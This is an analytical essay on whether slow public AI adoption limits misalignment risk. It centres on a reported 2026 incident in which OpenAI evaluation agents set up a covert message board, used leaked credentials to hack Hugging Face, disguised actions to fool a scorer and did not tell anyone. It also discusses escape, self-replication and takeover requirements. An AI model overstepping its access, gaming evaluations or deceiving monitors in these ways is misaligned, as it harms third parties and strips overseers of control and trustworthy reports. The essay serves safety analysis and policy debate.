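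AI agents have begun to do some of the research inside the companies that build them. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells. But if the company had relied on the result to supervise its next model, a subtle flaw could have mattered a great deal.

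Claude also reviews changes to Anthropic's code before the company accepts them, including changes that Claude wrote. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. The review is useful for finding ordinary mistakes but much less reassuring about misalignment, because the reviewer may be misaligned in the same way as the writer.

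Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they never predicted slow adoption in AI development. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect automation to increase gradually, without a sudden moment when AI begins to improve itself. Their main evidence of slow adoption came from decisions about individuals, such as defendants and patients, rather than from research. The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase will be continuous, but points out that a continuous increase can still be dangerously fast.

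Narayanan and Kapoor could also say that Claude earned its access. By Anthropic's account, engineers first copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then used agents that could edit files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Over the past year, staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. This resembles the gradual increase in access that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but it took about three years from the first chatbots, and the last steps took months. The increase was also based on evidence that the code works, which would not reveal a deceptive model that was waiting for more power.

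As the number of agents grows, people have fewer chances to notice such a model. Mint reported that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and that its monitoring system sent people about 50 high-priority cases a week. Engineers also see some of what their own agents do, but a person who supervises dozens of agents cannot watch each one as closely as an owner might watch a single robot on its first errands.

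The contrast with medicine suggests that danger alone does not slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that regulation often enforces the limits on high-stakes uses, and gave the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices as an example. Patients can also sue a hospital. An AI company needs no comparable approval to let an agent write training code, and many of the people a later failure might harm are not its customers. Fast adoption inside AI companies is therefore compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of why adoption is slow elsewhere. But they cannot count on the same delay in AI research unless companies or governments impose it.

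Requiring two people to approve access to model weights is a small example of such a limit. It applies no matter how well a model has performed or how useful faster access would be. Companies could similarly require separate approval before an agent starts a large training run or evaluates its successor, while leaving it free to fix bugs and draw charts. This would slow some research, and if only one company adopted the rule, it might worry about falling behind its competitors.

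## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents ran on a model that no customer had used, so the attack is unusually direct evidence on whether slow public diffusion limits what a misaligned system can do.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI published a technical report of its own at the same time.

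### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives software with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a string of data called a flag, which proves that the agent got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for days. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. It had also switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure everything the models could do.

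Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents that could not succeed looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some of them found that they could leave messages for each other in a software repository they all used. Within three hours of the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

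The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had no such check in place, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks immediately. Hundreds of them worked for days on ways to deceive the scorer they expected. As part of this work, they attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find information there about how the scorer operated.

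On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software to read private files and then run their own commands on its servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in, and about 700 took part in total. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

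According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters of linked computers. They also took credentials for other services, including the company's messaging platform. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a further change, which never went into use.

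Most of Hugging Face's customers were not harmed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face found no effect on other models or datasets that its customers use, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The agents' restraint deserves little credit for this. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical objections rarely changed what agents did, although one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The coordinators did not stop running until about nine and a half hours after an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but do not know what it was.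 Nobody knows how far the attack would have gone if the coordinators had continued.

### Missed warnings

Agents had started leaving notes for each other in May, during training. One needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a message asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. By 26 May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission.

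On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the repository and crashed it. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the repository. The company took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day.

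Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its cofounder Thomas Wolf, quoted in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, said the security team saw many simultaneous break-in attempts. Some were clumsy, but the way they ran in parallel soon ruled out an ordinary human attacker. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

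By OpenAI's account, a separate alert on 19 July led it to agents that were attacking its own infrastructure, and it found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. That was nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, instead alleges that OpenAI became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. On either account, Hugging Face had ended the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

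This sequence supports one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and undermines another. They expect failures to show up first in unimportant work, and this one did. The agent that asked strangers for a protein file did no harm, but its request revealed the same tendency that later mattered at Hugging Face. They also expect people to respond by shutting down or redesigning the system, but OpenAI repaired the repository and kept testing the same model. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance at the time.

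The agents didn't warn anyone either. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, but none did. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, while others saw no obvious way to report. If 1,200 human contractors had received the same invitation to hack another company, at least one would probably have told a manager.

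### An internal model and a released one

About 95% of the agents were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI calls the internal model a prototype "not intended for release" and says only a small number of its staff used it for research. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents.

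At least one model involved in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, had many users, which makes the case slightly less clear-cut. However, the copies in the attack were running inside OpenAI with fewer safeguards than customers' versions, and they gained no access from the model's public use. The attack would have been possible even if OpenAI had never released GPT-5.6 Sol.

After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the software and instructions from its commercial products. These additions could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. A second AI system that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's products would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and no outsider has checked them. If the results are right, customers had better protection from this kind of behaviour than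 Hugging Face had from OpenAI's research, a clear example of the weaker internal protection that Stix and colleagues expected.

Training seems to have made the behaviour worse. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that the model had sometimes been rewarded for cheating and for using infrastructure that was supposed to be off limits. Both the probing of infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased over one of the training runs behind the model. The model had also trained while the first message board existed, so deleting the old messages in July did not remove the habit from its weights.

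### The five dimensions in the attack

The table applies the five dimensions of deployment to the attack.

| Dimension | In the attack | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of adoption | A small number of OpenAI staff used the main model | OpenAI's decision not to release it |
| Access to systems and data | At first a test machine and a shared repository, later Hugging Face's production systems | Security at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
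| Affordances | Running code and installing software, later internet access and other people's credentials | The test's design, until agents got around it |
| Persistence | Several days for some agents, longer for their shared notes | The budget OpenAI gave each agent, and unexplained stoppages |
| Number of copies | Tens of thousands launched, about 1,200 in contact and about 700 in the attack | The number OpenAI chose to start |

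Breadth was close to zero while the other four were substantial, the combination Narayanan and Kapoor's critics had warned about. Access grew the most during the attack. OpenAI had given the agents very little, and they gained the rest by exploiting software flaws and using credentials that careless users had published. Assigning permissions more cautiously would have helped, but no one could have worked out from the permissions listed on 7 July what the agents could reach on 12 July.

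The message board also made persistence harder to measure. The agent that started the main board had a limited budget. When an agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared about ten hours later, the first agent passed on its notes, and the second then directed hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this second agent. Resetting one agent accomplishes less when another can continue from its notes. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights at OpenAI.

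Having many copies allowed some kinds of work that no single agent could have done. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets ran experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results. One tried to force its own machine to reset and promised to report what happened. It never reported back, and the others warned each other not to repeat the experiment. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

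The agents were nonetheless poor organisers. They impersonated each other by accident, and several reported patterns in the resets that did not exist. One asked for objections to a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a reply. Their worst mistake was to direct most of their effort at an obstacle that was not there. These mistakes fit METR's May assessment of agents' strategic judgement. The attack on Hugging Face succeeded anyway, which suggests that having many persistent copies can sometimes make up for bad judgement.

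### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, allowing more than one reason per agent. The systems labeled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

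Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the answers to their tasks, and OpenAI gives a similar account of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think getting information about the scorer was the more important goal. On either interpretation, the agents were trying to pass a test. Nobody has found evidence that they were seeking lasting control over OpenAI, and the incident cannot show whether a model with such a goal exists.

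The 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials still matter because some agents, like the system in the paperclip thought experiment, acquired access because it might help them reach their goal. But they did so within a single evaluation, and most of their broader projects went no further after their runs ended.

The agents' attempts at concealment also had a narrow purpose. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent disguised actions as something else. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. However, Wijk and colleagues found disguised actions in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, so a method designed to mislead a scorer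 could also mislead a human investigator.

All these findings are somewhat uncertain, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They report that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. They did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. The basic facts, such as the number of messages, are more certain than the account of motives.

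### Incidents at other companies and later in the year

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also broken into real systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its AI systems hacked into places they should not have.

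The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). This rate is more informative than a list of incidents because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong. But it applies only to the institute's test conditions, so it does not measure how often agents misbehave inside companies.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, and to databases of code that many applications use. IBTimes UK names Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation and the code repository RubyGems among the places involved. An agent that reaches medical records has reached much more sensitive data than a benchmark, even if it was only looking for help with a test. The allegations have not been tested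 in court.

The California Attorney General also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued. The larger figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded, and nobody can turn it into a rate without the number of tests. But if the allegation is accurate, the public knew about only a third of the incidents, and people outside the company could hardly learn from the rest, whatever the pace of public diffusion.

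### A warning shot, an accident or negligence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, considers the attack a major warning shot and thinks it could be the last clear one, though she was speaking for herself and not for METR. Six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating was one agent editing a test or opening a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days and tried to cover their tracks. She wrote that, compared with those earlier cases, this felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot".

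Cotra's reading accounts well for how quickly the behaviour grew in scale and ambition. It is weaker as a measurement, because there is no agreed scale for how close cheating at a test is to a takeover. The agents also barely tried to hide from people, so their behaviour is little evidence of how well they could hide. In late August, Cotra made a testable prediction that frontier agents would probably be able to establish a covert and persistent rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

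Even after the attack on his company, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero" in November, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Exame notes that this is a personal estimate, and that one incident cannot be used to calculate how often future catastrophes will occur. The same is true of Cotra's estimate. Delangue also has a commercial interest in the debate, because his company depends on developers being free to share models.

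The Foundation for American Innovation sees the attack as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents in complicated and tightly connected systems, such as nuclear power stations, where small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. OpenAI similarly blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The tasks were impossible, the model was unusually persistent, and the agents happened to share a repository with unknown flaws. This reading explains how the attack could happen without anyone intending it and without a power-seeking model.

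It explains less well why similar incidents kept happening. Agents improvised message boards in May, June and July, and other companies had their own breaches. Unlike faults in a power station, these agents searched for gaps and shared what they found. Suppose two safeguards each fail against a given agent 1% of the time, independently. Each agent then has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past both. If 20,000 agents try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%, and that agent can tell the others.

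California rejects talk of rogue AI altogether. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The missed warnings from May to July are strong evidence for this view. NPR reports that OpenAI has also admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Narayanan and Kapoor later conceded that they had been too confident about companies taking basic precautions, which also supports California's view.

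OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a poor defence against a charge of negligence, since several companies can be careless at once, but it does show that the state's explanation is incomplete. Weak oversight explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. Several of the software flaws were also previously unknown, so ordinary good practice might have reduced the damage without preventing every escape.

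These explanations mostly concern different parts of the same event, and none depends on how many customers OpenAI had. If poor governance was the main cause, better monitoring and stricter isolation should make such incidents rare. If the models' tendencies were the main cause, incidents should continue in new forms as agents improve, even at a company that has tightened its security.

An episode on 20 September gives some support to both. OpenAI had strengthened its security by then, but California alleges, according to IBTimes UK, that an agent still escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with more than a week in July. But the run did not stop automatically, and it continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

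## Whether a system with few users could gain catastrophic power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July took over dozens of machines and lost them within days. A breach of this kind gives an AI system access that nobody meant it to have. A catastrophe would require the system to keep that access and add to it until people could no longer take it back.

To gain catastrophic power, a rogue system would have to keep running after people tried to stop it, and it would have to find more computing power. It would probably also need a more capable successor, money, human help, and eventually some control over physical machinery. Needing all of these makes success less likely, but meeting one requirement can make others easier to meet. For example, a system that can steal money can rent computers, and a much more capable successor would be better at meeting all the other requirements.

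AI companies make the same distinction between breach and catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models unlikely compared with harm from internal use, for misalignment that the company already knows about or that appears only in particular contexts. These are a developer's judgements of its own products, but the second supports the critics' view that most of this risk does not come from public adoption.

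### Staying in operation and finding more computers

OpenAI's agents never left the company's hardware, so OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time by switching them off. A system would need a copy of its weights running elsewhere to survive a shutdown.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models for the skills this would take. Its *RepliBench* tests, published in April 2025, cover obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new hardware and staying there. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine groups when given the hardest versions. The models could rent machines from cloud companies and get weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies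 that would last. In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

The 60% figure does not measure the chance that a model could escape, because the tests use simplified environments and mostly examine one skill at a time, whereas a real escape would require many steps in a row without anyone noticing. A system with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6^4), and defenders would be trying to stop it. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. However, these results predate the models behind the 2026 incidents, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

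Surviving outside depends on public adoption only indirectly, through the number of suitable servers that an escaped copy could rent or break into.

A system that ran only inside its developer's company would need none of this. Stix and colleagues think some of the most advanced systems may run this way, possibly for as long as they are in service. They worry most about "scheming" systems, which pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Such a system could get computing power from its developer by doing useful research, but it would have to avoid detection for much longer than the agents in July did, and those agents were poor at hiding.

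### Better successors

Much of the disagreement about catastrophic power depends on whether AI can rapidly improve itself. In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expected a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. It thought the resulting models would be so capable that judgements made in 2025 about what AI can't do would no longer matter.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong such a loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power for training. Better algorithms make a model more capable for the same amount of computing power. The more capable model adds to its developer's research effort, which produces still better algorithms. If the loop is too weak, each round adds less than the one before.

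The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities, and it has to exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.
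- **The effect of capability on research effort.** Almost no direct evidence exists for this quantity, so they calculate how large it would need to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each additional point on the index.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough comparison with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 4^(1/16) is roughly 1.09. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56. A 1% gain in efficiency would eventually lead to a further gain of 0.56%, then about 0.3%, and the gains would shrink towards zero. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong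 enough" to sustain an acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

This is useful evidence that a runaway process has not already begun, but the margin is not reassuring. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3), and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% in the rough comparison. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the average would be only about 4% a point, too low to pass either threshold.

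Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and describes the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers. METR's November assessment estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Both could be right if much of the increase came from more chips or staff. Even a lasting doubling caused by AI would not show that the acceleration sustains itself, because a laboratory's pace can double and then level off.

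The system card adds that external tests were consistent with its conclusion, but those tests were limited. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR described the evaluation as preliminary and did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

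The central loop, in which AI helps improve AI algorithms, does not depend on public adoption. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while economic output barely changed. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, because AI is best at tasks whose answers a computer can check.

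However, a second loop depends on adoption. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips and data for training still better models. If people are slow to pay for AI, this loop weakens, although AI companies currently rely more on investors than on revenue. Computing power could matter a great deal, because some better algorithms may be useful only in larger training runs. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, doubling efficiency from 50 to 100 would double capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Doubling efficiency again would achieve nothing until the company bought more chips.

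Buying and running AI chips is getting harder in some places. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that, if AI progress continues to depend on computing power, even minor obstacles to deploying models will slow revenue and therefore growth in computing power. Slow diffusion could delay more capable models, but a developer could still use the chips it already has.

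A system that escaped its developer would have a much harder time improving itself than one that stayed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An escaped system with a few stolen servers could not run experiments on anything close to that scale. A misaligned system is therefore much more likely to get a better successor by helping its developer build one than by escaping.

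### Money and human help

A rogue system could steal money, earn it or persuade people to hand it over. Opus 4.7 failed to make any money from $5,000 in METR's test, which suggests that earning was still difficult in early 2026. Wide adoption of AI would probably make earning easier. If thousands of firms let AI agents buy and sell for them, a bank would have less reason to look closely at one more agent.

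An AI that needs human help might have to persuade people to give it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them using simple software, at persuading others to act against their own interest. They suspect that human performance is already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project replies that in every field, exceptional people have been surpassed by even more exceptional ones. Someone who had met only the residents of one village could not predict how persuasive the world's most charismatic person is.

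*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that tested part of this question. In three of them, participants discussed a political issue by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. It remained more persuasive even after the debaters spent eight more hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written.

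In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants then chose how much of the bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later and did not detect a lasting effect from either.

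The donation test measures whether a short text conversation can get people to give a small, unexpected sum to a respectable cause, not whether AI could talk an engineer into disabling an alarm or a bank clerk into approving a fraudulent payment. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier test in which people could lose a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. A £1 donation is an even weaker test of their prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues call the stakes low. They also note that the participants were volunteers in a paid study, and that the AI might have less of an advantage over someone the listener already knew and trusted.

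The results therefore leave the prediction largely untested but weaken the reasoning behind it. The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it was unclear how far to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. If slow typing counts as one, people's underlying skill at persuasion might still match the AI's, but that would make little difference to whoever is being persuaded.

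A rogue system could pay people for help, so it might not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interest. For example, a technician who replaces a faulty server for the usual fee has no reason to ask who owns the model running on it. The system would still need money and a plausible identity.

An AI system would have to reach millions of people to influence a whole electorate, and platforms could block it or demand proof of identity. It would not need public adoption to influence its overseers, because the staff it would have to reach already talk to it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could sway the people auditing it. In their experiments, the effect on opinions mostly faded within months, but they did not test whether repeated conversations, which are closer to the situation inside an AI company, would sustain it.

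### Spies, power stations and factories

The AI Futures Project expects ordinary security to fail against much stronger systems, and it explains why with a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens. Mickens divides attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password and some care with emails will stop everyone else, but nothing will stop the Mossad, which would, if necessary, use a drone to replace its target's phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

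The Project argues that ordinary cybersecurity works because defenders can assume that they know which programs are on their side, that attackers will spend less than a state would, and that hackers, even if they escape arrest, cannot overturn the legal system that forbids hacking. A hostile superintelligence would undermine all these assumptions, so the Project thinks it is better to avoid creating one than to try to defend against it. The first assumption has already failed at OpenAI, where the company's own agents seized control of one of its repositories. Nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests that the others have failed.

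The Mossad, however, relies on a state's budget, buildings and aircraft as well as on clever employees. People own and run the machines that an AI system depends on, including the power stations that supply its electricity and the factories that make its chips, and they can cut the power. A system that attacked the electricity grid might also shut down the computers it was running on, and without working factories it could not replace a chip that failed. Breaking into a factory's computers might be enough to stop production, but making anything new would still require materials, maintenance and usually many workers.

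The AI Futures Project concedes that robots and factories present more barriers than office work does, but thinks these can be overcome, partly because advanced AI could help with the engineering and the bureaucracy. That may be right, but it assumes that more capable successors to current systems already exist and that people cooperate with them. Systems like those of 2026 depend on human infrastructure, which is a strong reason to expect that even a serious breach would fall short of a takeover.

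People may be unable to switch off a dangerous AI system if they don't know which machines it runs on, or unwilling to if doing so would cause too much damage. Slow diffusion reduces the second problem. A government could shut down a data centre full of research agents with little harm to the public, but it would hesitate if hospitals and food suppliers relied on the same data centre. Slow diffusion also delays AI from gaining control of factories, vehicles and power stations, since this happens mainly as their owners install it. The main exception is the military, because one armed force could give an AI system control of dangerous machines while hardly anyone else used it.

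### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without any AI system having to escape, deceive anyone or seize control. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work more cheaply, these institutions will have less reason to serve the public, and people will have less power to make them do so.

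Each step toward relying on AI could look sensible to whoever takes it. A company that refuses to automate its accounting may lose business to one that does. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies may listen to them more than to voters, and the companies can use their wealth to influence the rules. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a state with automated weapons may not need their consent. Changes in one part of society make changes in others more likely, and people's votes and spending could eventually have little effect.

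Much of this would not count as misalignment, because every system might do exactly what its owner wanted. Misalignment could still make it worse. If thousands of organisations let AI systems draft their rules and choose their staff, and those systems slightly favoured other AI systems, the effects would add up even if no single decision looked alarming.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by an uncontrollable AI, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms slowly weaken political and economic institutions. If AI is a normal technology, they expect accumulative harms, such as growing inequality, concentration of power and the decline of a free press, to matter far more than catastrophic misalignment. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, whereas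 Kulveit and colleagues think a gradual loss of human influence could become permanent.

This disagreement depends on whether institutions will keep needing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. That would preserve some human influence, because supervisors can object to what a system does. But this influence would last only as long as employers found human supervisors worth paying.

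Slow diffusion clearly limits this risk, because the risk depends partly on broad adoption. A single AI company could run a million agents without making a country's workers, voters or soldiers unnecessary. Society as a whole would have to replace them, one role at a time. Cunningham and colleagues think that such transitions may do more harm the faster they happen, and that laws and democratic procedures could fail to keep up with fast change. They add that it might briefly give political elites enough extra power to capture public institutions. A change that takes 40 years instead of five gives voters several more elections to object while governments and employers still need them.

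## Whether slow adoption gives defenders and regulators time

Slow adoption gives people time to prepare for a misaligned system, but they have to use that time. If hospitals and power companies are still running the same vulnerable software in ten years, the delay will have postponed the danger without reducing it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore combine their prediction of slow diffusion with a policy they call resilience.

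In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea of resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm, from Marchant and Stevens, who describe four ways to govern a new technology. Governments can analyse its risks or take precautions before it does harm, and afterwards they can hold companies liable or rely on resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to establish before deployment. They think liability works better, but the cause of a particular harm is often unclear. Their definition of resilience includes preparing in advance, so that a shock such as the theft of a model's weights is less likely to cause harm and any harm is less severe.

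One of their examples of adaptation is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices to which automated trading may have contributed. Regulators responded with new limits, including circuit breakers that pause trading. They could do so because the markets recovered, so the example is less reassuring if the first serious failure of a misaligned AI system might be irreversible.

### What resilience would involve

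Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups. One protects institutions that AI might weaken, such as the free press. Another builds the ability to respond, for example by bringing more technical experts into government. A third consists of more specific measures, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, mandatory reporting of harm, and incentives for defenders to use AI. They consider all of these worthwhile however AI develops.

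They are more cautious about the remaining group, which includes open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and dividing oversight among several regulators that might compete with each other. They recommend going ahead with these for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

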